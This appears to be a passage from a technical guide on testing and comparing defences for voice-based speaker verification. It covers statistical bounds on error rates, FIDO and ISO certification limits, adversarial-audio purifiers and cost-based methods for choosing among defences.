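A test without a single false acceptance doesn't show that the FAR is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

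(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a FAR of at most 1 in 10,000, the bank needs about 30,000 trials without an error. It needs more if any errors occur:

| False acceptances observed | Independent trials needed for a 95% upper bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,100 |

The tester should choose the number of trials in advance, because adding trials until the result looks good gives a bad system extra chances to pass.

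### Why 30,000 trials can be worth far fewer

These calculations assume that trials are independent. Trials that share a speaker or microphone are not, because a hoarse or unusual voice, or a poor microphone, tends to cause repeated failures. Ten thousand recordings from one synthesiser may show very precisely how a countermeasure handles that synthesiser, but they provide hardly any evidence about how it will handle another.

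If each speaker contributes m trials, and the outcomes of two trials from the same speaker have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of trials is roughly

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If the 500 trials above came from 25 speakers with 20 trials each, and ρ were 0.2, they would be equivalent to only about 104 independent trials. The margin would grow from 3.9 to 8.4 points.

Pairing everyone with everyone else makes the problem worse. A group of 245 people forms 245 × 244 ÷ 2 = 29,890 pairs, almost the 30,000 error-free trials that the rule of three requires to support a FAR of at most 1 in 10,000. But each person appears in 244 of those pairs, so the pairs are not independent. If the tester used each person only once, there would be 122 pairs, and a test without errors would support a FAR of at most 2.5%. The bound that the full set of pairs supports is somewhere between these two figures.

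A better way to estimate the uncertainty is to resample whole speakers, a form of bootstrapping. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), which sets the rules for an industry certification scheme, gives a procedure for the FAR:

1. Draw as many people as the test had, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each person drawn, draw reference recordings from the other people in the same way.
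3. Draw from that person's own verification attempts, again with replacement.
4. Compute the FAR, then repeat the whole process at least 1,000 times.

The spread of the results shows how much the FAR depends on who took part. If one person caused most of the errors, the FAR rises sharply in any resample that includes that person several times. The method doesn't work when the test found no errors, because every resample then has a FAR of zero. FIDO's rules use the rule of three in that case. Resampling also can't represent kinds of speaker or attack missing from the test.

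### A thousand trials against 37,720

Wu and colleagues' study of purification with self-supervised models offers a direct check on a small sample. Computing adversarial recordings is slow, so they ran most of their experiments on 1,000 randomly chosen trials, but they also published some results for the complete list of 37,720. Here are the error rates under the five-step attack:

| System | AdvFAR, complete | AdvFAR, subset | AdvFRR, complete | AdvFRR, subset |
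|---|---|---|---|---|
| x-vector alone | 66.21% | 67.29% | 78.98% | 82.25% |
| x-vector with purifier | 26.17% | 26.21% | 24.28% | 27.06% |
| r-vector alone | 76.44% | 72.30% | 59.20% | 64.29% |
| r-vector with purifier | 21.68% | 20.82% | 19.63% | 22.73% |

Wu and colleagues judged the two sets of results consistent, which is fair for their main conclusion, because the purifier cuts the error rates on both lists by tens of points, far more than the sampling error. But the close match between 26.17% and 26.21% is partly luck, since a gap of three points would have been unsurprising.

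AdvFRR is higher on the subset in every row, by 2.8 to 5.1 points. All four rows use the same target trials, so they aren't four separate pieces of evidence, and the random draw may have picked some harder trials. The threshold may also have moved. For the r-vector system alone, AdvFAR fell while AdvFRR rose, as would happen with a slightly higher threshold. A threshold found on 1,000 genuine trials has its own sampling error, which the simple margin formula doesn't include.

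(The study describes the subset as 500 target and 500 non-target trials. Rates out of 500 would be multiples of 0.2%, and 26.21% isn't one. All eight subset rates in the table fit 462 target and 538 non-target trials instead, with 141 acceptances out of 538 giving the 26.21%. The margin for that figure becomes 3.7 points instead of 3.9.)

The subset is much less reliable for detection costs at a strict threshold. On genuine speech, the minimum detection cost rose from 0.513 on the complete list to 0.608 on the subset for the x-vector system, and from 0.639 to 0.792 for the r-vector system. This cost assumes that only 1% of trials are target trials, so if both errors are assigned the same cost, the FAR counts 99 times as heavily as the FRR. With 538 non-target trials, one extra false acceptance adds 99 ÷ 538 ≈ 0.18 to the normalised cost, which is more than the difference between the complete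 list and the subset for either system.

Even the complete list of 37,720 trials holds less information than the same number of independent trials would, because the trials reuse 4,874 recordings and each recording appears in about 15 trials on average.

### Two defences on the same trials

When a tester compares two defences, the uncertainty that matters is that of the difference between them. Running both on the same trials usually reduces it, because a recording that is hard for one defence is often hard for the other. These figures are invented:

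| 1,000 attacks | Defence B stops it | Defence B lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence A stops it** | 895 | 5 |
| **Defence A lets it through** | 25 | 75 |

Defence A lets through 10% of the attacks and defence B 8%. If the results had come from two separate sets of 1,000 attacks, the difference would be 2 points with a margin of 2.5, and the tester couldn't say which defence was better. On shared trials, only the 30 attacks on which the defences disagree matter. The standard error of the difference is

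√(25 + 5 − (25 − 5)² ÷ 1,000) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.0054

so the margin shrinks to 1.1 points, and B is clearly better on these attacks. McNemar's test makes the same comparison by asking how often 30 coin tosses would split as unevenly as 25 to 5. The answer is about once in 3,000.

Published error rates don't show how many trials were decided differently with and without a defence, and that number can determine whether a change in errors is distinguishable from chance. In the 2026 tests by Bai and colleagues, the codec DAC raised rejections from 25 to 34 among 2,000 genuine target trials. If the 34 include all of the original 25, the codec caused nine new rejections and prevented none, which would happen by chance about once in 250 tests. If the two groups don't overlap, the codec caused 34 new rejections and prevented 25, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time.

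Both calculations still treat the trials as independent. To account for trials that share speakers, the tester can resample speakers as before, compute both defences' error rates on each resample, and measure the spread of the difference between them.

### What the ISO standards call these errors

Two international standards supply most of the vocabulary for biometric testing. ISO/IEC 19795-1:2021 covers tests of recognition accuracy, and ISO/IEC 30107-3:2023 covers tests against presentation attacks, which are attacks made through the sensor, such as holding a loudspeaker to the microphone. Their main rates for attacks and genuine users are:

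| Rate | What it counts | What the tester is testing |
|---|---|---|
| Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) | Attacks of one type that the countermeasure takes for genuine | The countermeasure |
| Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) | Genuine presentations that the countermeasure takes for attacks | The countermeasure |
| Impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) | Attacks of one type that the system accepts as the claimed person | The complete system |
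| False reject rate (FRR) | Genuine attempts that the system rejects | The complete system |

In the earlier example of two checks in a row, the APCER is 10% but the IAPAR is 4%, and the BPCER is 2% but the complete system's FRR is 4.94%. A limit on one of these rates therefore can't be compared with a limit on another.

The FIDO rules also draw on the ISO standards for what a test report must include. It must give the thresholds, the people tested, the uncertainty of the results and the method used to estimate that uncertainty.

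### The FIDO limits

FIDO's scheme certifies biometric components for login devices, including voice recognition. A laboratory tests the complete system, from microphone to decision. The vendor chooses the threshold, and the laboratory must keep it fixed for genuine users, ordinary impostors and attacks. This is stricter than the common research practice of finding a new EER threshold for each condition.

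| | BioLevel 1 | BioLevel 1+ | BioLevel 2 | BioLevel 2+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the accuracy test | 25 | 245 | 25 | 245 |
| FAR limit | 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |
| FRR limit | 7% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| IAPAR limit for each attack type | 15% | 15% | 7% | 7% |

(A passage elsewhere in the same document assigns the 0.01% limit to BioLevels 2 and 2+ instead of 1+ and 2+. The table is probably right, because 25 people form only 300 pairs, far too few to support 0.01%.)

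FIDO's rates are per transaction. A transaction ends when the system accepts or rejects the user, and it may include several attempts, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the rates for single recordings in research papers.

The upper bounds on FAR and FRR have to be under the limits, not just the measured rates, but at 80% confidence instead of the usual 95%. With no errors, the bound is 1.61 ÷ n, and 180 people would be enough for a FAR of 0.01%, but the FIDO Alliance requires 245. In its simulation of a test with 298,900 impostor comparisons, a system could pass with up to 23 false acceptances, whereas a 95% bound would allow only 17. The simulation distributed the errors at random. Real errors cluster around particular people, which widens the bootstrap interval, so a real system would probably need fewer than 23 false acceptances to pass.

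At the two levels with 25 people, the vendor must also document a FAR of at most 1 in 10,000 from its own tests.

Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime* reports that a fingerprint sensor was certified with a FAR of 0%, against a limit of 1%, and an FRR of 3.6%, against a limit of 7%. If the laboratory tested the minimum of 25 people, it found no false accepts in 300 pairs, which gives a 95% upper bound of 1% on the FAR. The FRR would fit nine rejections in 250 transactions, ten per person.

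### How FIDO tests attacks on voice

For the attack test, the laboratory enrols 15 people and picks 14 attack types, six from Level A and eight from Level B. It presents each attack ten times against each person, which makes 150 presentations per type and 2,100 in total. For voice, the levels look like this:

| Level | Voice attacks | Does the laboratory test it? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Replay of any recording of the person, with ordinary equipment | Yes |
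| B | Replay of the exact passphrase, words cut and pasted together, high-quality recordings, cheap and readily available voice cloning | Yes |
| C | Sophisticated synthesis trained on long recordings, skilled human mimics | No |

The laboratory chooses from these examples, so a certificate doesn't guarantee that it tried voice cloning. The rules also count each make and model of recorder or loudspeaker as a separate attack type. Six Level A types could therefore be the same replay through six loudspeakers, which is much less variety than the number suggests. (Four of the eight Level B types must be tailored to the technology under test, which helps.)

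FIDO's 7% limit allows ten successful attacks in 150 presentations. Unlike the FAR and FRR limits, it applies to the measured rate with no allowance for sampling error. A system with a true acceptance rate of 10% for one attack type would pass on that type about one time in nine, even if the presentations were independent, which they aren't because the laboratory uses each of 15 people ten times. If no attack succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the true acceptance rate is 2% when each presentation is treated as an independent trial, but about 18% when each person is.

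Allowing retries also raises an attacker's chance of getting in. The FIDO Alliance gives the example of a device that allows five transactions before asking for a PIN. At an IAPAR of 7%, an attacker would get in about 30% of the time if the five transactions were independent. The true figure may be lower because a recording that fails once will often fail again, but an attacker can use five different recordings.

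ISO/IEC 30107-3 is a standard for testing and reporting, and laboratories that test against it may apply their own limits. iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022) lists a harder test, in which a complete system may accept at most 1% of 300 presentations, using five attack types and six people. The typical attacks at that level are face masks and 3D animation, so the figures are useful for comparing test sizes but are not a requirement for voice. The laboratory also limits materials to 300 dollars per attack type.

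### Android and NIST

Google added two attack measures for Android. The spoof acceptance rate (SAR) is the chance that the system accepts a recording of the real user. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* gives the example of an attacker who plays back the owner saying "Ok, Google". The imposter acceptance rate is the chance that the system accepts somebody who mimics the user (Android Developers Blog, 2018).

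Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication vs AI threats* reports that Android sorts biometrics into three classes and that manufacturers need independent tests of the SAR, along with checks of the FAR and FRR. The top class allowed a SAR of up to 7% in 2023, but Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reports that critics wanted a limit closer to 1%. The second article calls the limit an APCER, but Android's definition concerns acceptance by the biometric system, which is closer to an IAPAR.

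In 2021, Biometric Update reported that ID R&D's voice system met Android's accuracy threshold, with a FAR of 1 in 50,000 and an average FRR of 9.9% in a third-party test. By the rule of three, showing that a system's FAR is no higher than 1 in 50,000 takes about 150,000 independent trials without a false acceptance.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) forbid voice comparison, but they cover people logging in to government systems over a network. A private bank may still use voice, though it can't cite the guidelines to support that choice.

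### What the standards leave out

FIDO's list of voice attacks doesn't include adversarial audio. An attacker could play a perturbed recording through a loudspeaker, which would be an ordinary presentation attack, but the rules don't require a laboratory to try it. An attacker could also bypass the microphone by feeding a file straight into the phone line or the app, which testers call an injection attack. FIDO has a rule on injection only for remote face checks, where the vendor documents its protections and the laboratory reviews the documents. NIST's latest revision adds requirements for detecting injection, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. Such detection might stop a perturbed file from reaching the verifier, but it wouldn't show whether the verifier can withstand one.

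Noise also gets little attention in the FIDO rules. They call for variation between a user's attempts and give examples for faces, fingerprints and irises, but none for voices. Laboratories need not test every environment that makes false rejections more likely, so a certified system may still reject many customers calling from a busy street. An optional test checks that the FRR stays below 6% in each group by age, gender and skin tone. For a voice system, the vendor and laboratory can agree to group users by spoken language too.

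FIDO's rules don't limit memory, arithmetic or energy, and their only time figure is a recommendation that a transaction take no more than 30 seconds. A purifier that needed several gigabytes of memory and kept each customer waiting for 20 seconds could pass. The tests also measure only the finished system, so they don't separate the false rejections a defence adds from those the verifier would have made anyway.

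## Comparing defences on errors, accuracy and resources together

A bank choosing between defences will usually find that none has the best error rates, delay and memory use. *Scalable Ensemble-based Detection Method against Adversarial Attacks for speaker verification* (2023) describes a trade-off among purifiers, in which stronger ones remove more of a perturbation but do more harm to genuine speech.

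### Dominance and the trade-off frontier

One defence dominates another if it is no worse on every measure and better on at least one. For example, if one purifier runs faster than another and has lower error rates on both genuine and attacked speech, someone who cares only about those three measures has no reason to choose the slower one. The defences that no other defence dominates form the trade-off frontier, and switching from one of them to another always makes at least one measure worse.

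The July 2026 study by Bai and colleagues introduced a purifier that learns what noise to add, and it has enough measurements to try this comparison. The study starts from an older purifier, AudioPure.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, designed AudioPure to protect systems that recognise spoken commands. (They are not the team behind the nine-model purifier.) It works like this:

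1. AudioPure scales the waveform x down slightly and adds random noise z, which gives √ᾱ × x + √(1 − ᾱ) × z. A fixed schedule makes ᾱ smaller as the number of steps rises, so more steps mean more noise.
2. A neural network estimates the noise in the result, and AudioPure removes some of it. This happens once for each step.
3. The recogniser receives the cleaned waveform.

AudioPure needs no adversarial examples and no retraining of the recogniser. Its network comes from the audio-generation model in *DiffWave* (2020) and was trained on one-second recordings of spoken digits.

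Bai and colleagues ran the complete AudioPure and its noising stage alone on 4,000 verification trials, half of them target trials. The attacker used 50 steps and knew the verifier, ECAPA-TDNN, but not the purifier:

| Version | Steps | Genuine EER | EER under attack | RTF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | – | 1.25% | 69.35% | About 0.007 |
| Complete AudioPure | 1 | 2.90% | 3.85% | 0.078 |
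| Complete AudioPure | 2 | 4.35% | 4.70% | 0.133 |
| Complete AudioPure | 3 | 6.40% | 7.00% | 0.212 |
| Noising stage alone | 1 | 2.80% | 4.05% | 0.007 |
| Noising stage alone | 2 | 4.15% | 4.90% | 0.007 |
| Noising stage alone | 3 | 5.70% | 5.95% | 0.007 |

The study measured the real-time factors (RTFs) on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a desktop GPU, and included the verifier's processing time. It gives no RTF for the system without a purifier. The RTF of 0.007 is for a version that scaled the recording but added no noise. This version had the same error rates as the system without a purifier, so the noise provides the protection.

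Neither one-step version dominates the other, because the noising stage alone is better on genuine speech and 11 times faster, while the complete version is better under attack. The one-step noising stage dominates all four two-step and three-step versions. The complete one-step version dominates only the complete versions among those four, because the noising-only versions run faster than it does.

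This result depends on the size of the attack. In Wu and colleagues' own tests on spoken digits, with audio samples on a scale from −1 to 1, one-step AudioPure had 94% accuracy when the attacker could change each sample by up to 0.002, but 0% when the limit was 0.016. With five steps, accuracy was 84% at the smaller limit and 69% at the larger one. The attack in the table had a limit of 30, presumably in 16-bit audio units, which would be about 0.0009 on the same scale. The extra steps might be worthwhile against a larger perturbation.

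The system without a purifier is also on the frontier because it has the lowest error rate on genuine speech. Whether a bank should accept 1.55 points more error on genuine speech for 65 points less under attack depends on how common attacks are, which dominance doesn't take into account. The break-even attack share would help, but calculating it requires error rates at one fixed threshold, and these are EERs.

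### When a small difference decides

The gaps between the two one-step versions are tiny. With 2,000 target trials, 0.10 points is two trials and 0.20 points is four.

The same study shows how much such figures vary by chance. With one diffusion step, DiffWave's schedule multiplies the speech by 0.99995 and the noise by 0.01, so the noising stage amounts to adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Bai and colleagues also tested this added noise as a separate defence. Its EER was 2.95% on genuine speech and 3.80% under attack, compared with 2.80% and 4.05% for the noising stage. These differences between two runs of practically the same defence are larger than those between the noising stage and the complete AudioPure.

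If a tester treats gaps within the sampling error as ties, the noising stage alone dominates the complete AudioPure on these three measures, because it is faster by far more than chance could explain. The study's adaptive attacks complicate that conclusion.

### A purifier that learns which noise to add

In place of the slow denoising, Bai and colleagues trained a network to choose better noise. Training repeats these steps:

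1. Take a genuine recording and make an adversarial version of it with a 50-step attack on ECAPA-TDNN.
2. Have the network predict a noise signal for each of the two recordings, and blend the prediction with random noise. (The blend has a mixing factor of 0.7, where 1 would mean random noise alone.)
3. Mix the blended noise into each recording in the proportions that AudioPure's first stage would use.
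4. Use the verifier, which stays unchanged, to compare both results with the original genuine recording.
5. Adjust the network if either similarity score is below 0.9. A score of 0.6 adds a penalty of 0.3, while a score of 0.95 adds none. A smaller penalty discourages loud noise.

In use, the network predicts the noise once, the system mixes it into the speech, and the verifier scores the result without any denoising. The number of steps changes only the proportions of speech and noise, so one, two and three steps take the same time.

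The study compares five versions of this predictor with nine other purifier settings. One of the others uses DAP, a diffusion purifier made for speaker verification and described in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification* (2023). It is designed to give the purified recording the same score against the enrolled voice as the clean recording would get. Another is based on *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which found that cleaner images need less noise. Bai and colleagues applied this idea to AudioPure by varying the number of steps between recordings.

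The table shows the results for ECAPA-TDNN. The white-box column averages three attacks at 10, 50 and 200 steps each, and the adaptive column is a 50-step attack by someone who knows the purifier completely:

| Defence | Genuine EER | White-box EER | Black-box attack success | Adaptive EER | RTF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 60.82% | 76.60% | – | – |
| DAP | 1.65% | 16.62% | 6.40% | – | 0.072 |
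| AudioPure, one step | 2.90% | 3.49% | 2.87% | 10.40% | 0.050 |
| AudioPure, variable steps | 2.95% | 3.72% | 3.20% | – | 1.085 |
| Added noise, 0.005 | 2.20% | 3.61% | 4.07% | – | 0.006 |
| Added noise, 0.01 | 2.95% | 3.49% | 3.13% | 41.60% | 0.006 |
| Added noise, 0.02 | 4.35% | 5.03% | 2.53% | – | 0.006 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 2.50% | 7.36% | 5.67% | – | 0.018 |
| DAC | 1.70% | 12.79% | 3.33% | – | 0.017 |
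| AcademiCodec | 5.35% | 7.83% | 2.40% | – | 0.017 |
| Learned noise, simply added | 4.30% | 5.69% | 3.07% | 53.30% | 0.014 |
| Learned noise, one step | 1.75% | 3.28% | 3.40% | 11.15% | 0.014 |
| Learned noise, two steps | 2.40% | 3.37% | 2.40% | 9.35% | 0.014 |
| Learned noise, then AudioPure's denoiser | 1.80% | 3.32% | 3.07% | 11.95% | 0.091 |
| Learned noise, then a retrained denoiser | 2.35% | 4.29% | 4.27% | 20.60% | 0.017 |

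Without the adaptive column, which has gaps, six of the 15 rows are dominated by another option. Two-step learned noise dominates both versions of AudioPure, AcademiCodec and the learned noise that is simply added. One-step learned noise dominates SpeechTokenizer and the version with the retrained denoiser. Nine rows remain, so the method doesn't narrow the choice much, because each extra measure gives an option another chance to be best at something.

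Some of the nine remain only because of very small advantages. DAC stays because its genuine EER is 0.05 points lower than that of one-step learned noise, a difference of one trial in 2,000, and its black-box EER is 0.07 points lower, though its white-box EER is almost four times as high. If the tester treats such small gaps as ties, DAC, DAP and the learned noise with AudioPure's denoiser all drop out.

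Averaging can also rule out a defence that does better in some settings. Two-step learned noise beats AudioPure on the white-box average, but AudioPure had the lower EER against the 50-step attack in the earlier table (3.85% compared with 4.10%). A tester who compared all nine white-box settings separately would therefore keep AudioPure on the frontier.

The outcome also depends on which measures the tester includes. Bai and colleagues added the retrained denoiser to make the speech sound better. On attacked recordings, it raised a standard quality score from 1.61 to 3.59, on a scale of about 1 to 4.6. This matters if somebody will listen to the purified recording, but a bank could keep the original for its staff and give the purified copy to the verifier.

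The predictor was partly facing attacks it knew, since one of the three white-box methods also supplied its training examples. It had not trained on the other two or on the black-box attack. It had also seen only attacks on ECAPA-TDNN, but it still worked with three other verifiers under the 50-step attack:

| Verifier | Genuine EER, without and with predictor | EER under attack, without and with predictor |
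|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 1.25%, 1.75% | 69.35%, 4.45% |
| CAM++ | 0.85%, 1.20% | 65.20%, 2.90% |
| ResNet | 0.70%, 1.00% | 69.95%, 0.70% |
| SimAMResNet | 0.20%, 0.35% | 57.45%, 0.70% |

The increases in EER on genuine speech are small in percentage points, but in relative terms they are at least 40% for every verifier. The study doesn't report how many customers the system would reject at a strict threshold, where the loss could be larger.

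### What the adaptive attacks change

When the attacker didn't know about the purifier, plain noise at 0.01 did as well as AudioPure and ran eight times faster. When the attacker did know, the EER rose to 41.60% with plain noise, compared with 10.40% with AudioPure. AudioPure's noising stage is practically the same defence as plain noise, so on its own it would probably fail in the same way. The slow denoising therefore seems to be worth the time when the evaluation includes adaptive attacks.

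However, AudioPure's denoising step barely changed the audio. On attacked recordings, the ratio of speech to distortion was 12.49 decibels after AudioPure and 12.42 after plain noise. If the two outputs are so similar, recordings made to beat plain noise might also beat AudioPure, but Bai and colleagues don't report testing this. AudioPure's low figure could be partly due to its denoising network hiding useful gradients from the attack, as other defences have done. Wu and colleagues averaged over repeated runs when attacking AudioPure and found that this hardly helped the attacker, but their test was on spoken digits.

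The same doubt applies to learned noise. An attack designed to beat the predictor should produce a higher EER with the predictor in place than without it. Adaptive recordings made against the simply added version did so, giving 53.30% with the predictor and 1.20% after Bai and colleagues removed it, which is no worse than genuine speech. Recordings made against the one-step version did the opposite, giving 11.15% with the predictor and 14.60% without it. The 11.15% therefore looks more like a lower bound on the EER a determined attacker could cause than a settled result.

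### Speed on two GPUs, and the missing memory figures

Bai and colleagues measured the RTFs in the 15-row table on an Nvidia L40S, a server GPU. One-step AudioPure had an RTF of 0.050 on the L40S and 0.078 on the RTX 3090. The predictor's RTF on the L40S was 0.014, so it is less than four times faster than one-step AudioPure on the same GPU. Comparing the 0.014 with the RTX 3090 figure would make the predictor seem almost six times faster.

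Comparisons between papers are even riskier. Wu and colleagues also used an RTX 3090, and reported that one-step AudioPure took 0.55 seconds to process a clip of about one second. That is an RTF of roughly 0.55, seven times the figure from Bai and colleagues. The software differed, and fixed overhead takes up a larger share of processing time on short clips. Both figures are of little use for estimating speed on a phone.

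AudioPure with a variable number of steps ran slower than real time, at an RTF of 1.085, and had slightly higher error rates than the version with a fixed number. Choosing the number of steps took far longer than the purification itself.

The study gives no memory figures for any purifier, but AudioPure's can be estimated from the size of its DiffWave model. *It's Raw! Audio Generation with State-Space Models* (2022) lists the DiffWave model for spoken digits at 24.1 million parameters, which take about 96 MB at four bytes each. ECAPA-TDNN has 6.4 million parameters, or about 26 MB, so the purifier is nearly four times the size of the verifier it protects.

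The activations may need more memory than that. According to *DiffWave*, each layer of this model has 256 channels, and it works directly on the waveform. At 16,000 samples per second, the output of one layer for a ten-second recording takes

256 × 16,000 × 10 × 4 bytes ≈ 164 MB

and the program will usually hold more than one such output at a time. The noise predictor is also based on DiffWave but has a different layout, and the study doesn't state its size. Memory therefore can't be one of the measures in this comparison, although it could well decide the matter on a small device.

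### Adding everything into one score

Since dominance leaves several options, the bank needs a further rule. The obvious one is to multiply each measure by a weight, add the results and choose the lowest total. Here are two invented defences:

| | Customers rejected | Attacks accepted | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 10% | 50 ms |
| B | 3% | 4% | 300 ms |

If the bank gives all three measures the same weight, the winner depends on the unit used for the delay. With the delay in seconds, A scores 2 + 10 + 0.05 = 12.05 and B scores 3 + 4 + 0.3 = 7.3, so B wins. With the delay in milliseconds, A scores 62 and B scores 307, so A wins.

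A common remedy is to rescale each measure so that the best candidate gets 0 and the worst gets 1. A then scores 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 and B scores 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so A wins. But if the bank gives attacks three times the weight of the other measures, A scores 3 and B still scores 2, so B wins.

Rescaling also makes the result depend on the other candidates. Suppose a vendor offers defence C, which rejects 6% of customers, accepts 10% of attacks and takes 2,000 ms. Both A and B dominate it, so nobody would choose it. But C widens the scales for rejections and delay, which makes B's disadvantages on those measures look small. With equal weights, A still scores 1, but B scores 0.25 + 0 + 0.13 = 0.38 and now wins.

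Choosing the defence with the lowest weighted sum can also rule out a reasonable compromise, whatever the weights. Suppose three defences have error rates of 1% and 9%, 6% and 6%, and 9% and 1% on two kinds of attack. None dominates another, but no choice of weights gives the 6% and 6% defence the lowest total. A bank that wanted no error rate above 8% would need that defence, and would have to use another method to select it.

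Weighted sums work well when the weights reflect real costs. The a-DCF, for example, weights each error by its assumed frequency and cost, which the bank can defend or correct. It is much harder to say how many stolen accounts 100 MB of memory is worth, because on most devices memory use doesn't matter until memory runs out.

### Setting limits before comparing costs

The alternative is to set limits on the false rejection rate, delay and memory, discard every defence that exceeds any of them, and choose the remaining defence with the lowest expected loss from attacks. The expected loss for each kind of attack is the number of attacks multiplied by the share the system accepts and the loss from each success, and the total is the sum across all kinds.

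This suits resources, which often have real limits, and it avoids mixing units. But it treats a near miss like a complete failure and gives no credit for doing better than a limit requires. A limit chosen because it is a round number can greatly affect the outcome.

Both problems show up when a phone maker and a bank's call centre choose from the same list. All the figures here are invented. The testers have recalibrated each system to the same FAR for ordinary impostors, and the delays are what each defence adds:

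| Defence | Customers rejected | Spoofs accepted | Adversarial audio accepted | Delay on phone | Delay on server | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 40% | 60% | 0 ms | 0 ms | 0 MB |
| Small countermeasure | 4.0% | 12% | 50% | 60 ms | 10 ms | 20 MB |
| Purifier | 3.6% | 38% | 5% | 700 ms | 60 ms | 250 MB |
| Small countermeasure and purifier | 4.6% | 11.4% | 4.2% | 760 ms | 70 ms | 270 MB |
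| Large countermeasure | 4.5% | 4% | 40% | 2,500 ms | 90 ms | 1,500 MB |
| Large countermeasure and purifier | 5.1% | 3.8% | 3.3% | 3,200 ms | 150 ms | 1,750 MB |

No defence on the list dominates another, so dominance doesn't help either buyer.

A phone maker wants users to unlock their phones by voice. It allows up to 5% false rejections, 300 ms of delay and 100 MB of memory. In every 100,000 attempts, it expects 50 spoofs, mostly replays, and one adversarial recording. It expects to lose $500 per break-in.

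For its call centre, the bank allows up to 5% false rejections, 500 ms of delay and 4,000 MB of memory. It expects 40 spoofs and 10 adversarial recordings per 100,000 calls, and a loss of 5,000 dollars per theft.

For the small countermeasure on the phone, the expected attack cost is (50 × 0.12 + 1 × 0.50) × 500 = 3,250 dollars. The other costs follow in the same way:

| Defence | Phone: attack cost | Phone: within limits? | Call centre: attack cost | Call centre: within limits? |
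|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,300 | Yes | $110,000 | Yes |
| Small countermeasure | $3,250 | Yes | $49,000 | Yes |
| Purifier | $9,525 | No | $78,500 | Yes |
| Small countermeasure and purifier | $2,871 | No | $24,900 | Yes |
| Large countermeasure | $1,200 | No | $28,000 | Yes |
| Large countermeasure and purifier | $967 | No | $9,250 | No |

The phone maker should choose the small countermeasure. Raising the phone's limits to one second and 300 MB would allow the combination with the purifier, but the combination would save only 379 dollars per 100,000 attempts and make every user wait another 700 ms.

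By its own rule, the call centre should choose the small countermeasure with the purifier. The rule excludes the large countermeasure with the purifier because that defence rejects 5.1% of customers and the limit is 5%. But a test with 2,000 target trials has a margin of error of about one percentage point at that rate, so it couldn't establish whether the defence's true rate is above or below the limit.

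The excluded defence would save another 15,650 dollars per 100,000 calls and reject about 500 more customers than the chosen one. It is the better choice if each extra rejection costs the bank less than about 31 dollars. When a rejected customer only has to answer two security questions, the cost is probably well below that, and the bank should relax its limit. The limit might be right if many rejected customers closed their accounts.

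This check is worth doing whenever a defence narrowly misses a limit. The buyer should list the near misses, work out what each limit costs, and repeat the calculation with other plausible attack numbers. If the call centre had no adversarial attacks, the large countermeasure alone would cost 8,000 dollars and the small one with the purifier would cost 22,800, so the choice within the limits would change.

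### What to report

The table below lists the information that would let another team repeat a comparison, or choose a defence using its own limits and prices. The right-hand column shows how much of this information Bai and colleagues' 2026 study provides.

| Information | In Bai and colleagues' study |
|---|---|
| Recordings, speakers and number of each kind of trial | 4,000 trials, with 50 target and 50 non-target trials per enrolled speaker |
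| Verifier, defence and strength settings | Four verifiers, with most comparisons on one |
| Attacks used to train the defence | 50-step attacks on one verifier for the main version |
| Method of setting the threshold | Fixed for the black-box attack, EER for the rest |
| FRR and FAR on genuine speech at the operating threshold | Not given |
| Share of each attack accepted at that same threshold | Black-box attack only |
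| Perturbation limits, steps and queries | Limits and steps |
| Adaptive attacker's knowledge and effort | Full knowledge, 50 steps of one attack on one verifier |
| Repeated runs and margins of error | Not given |
| RTF, hardware and what the timing includes | Given for two GPUs, with the verifier included |
| Median and 95th-percentile delay on the intended device | Not given |
| Parameters and peak memory | Parameters of the verifiers only |
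| Attack shares, error costs and limits behind any recommendation | Not given |
| Code and the score of every trial | Code and audio examples |
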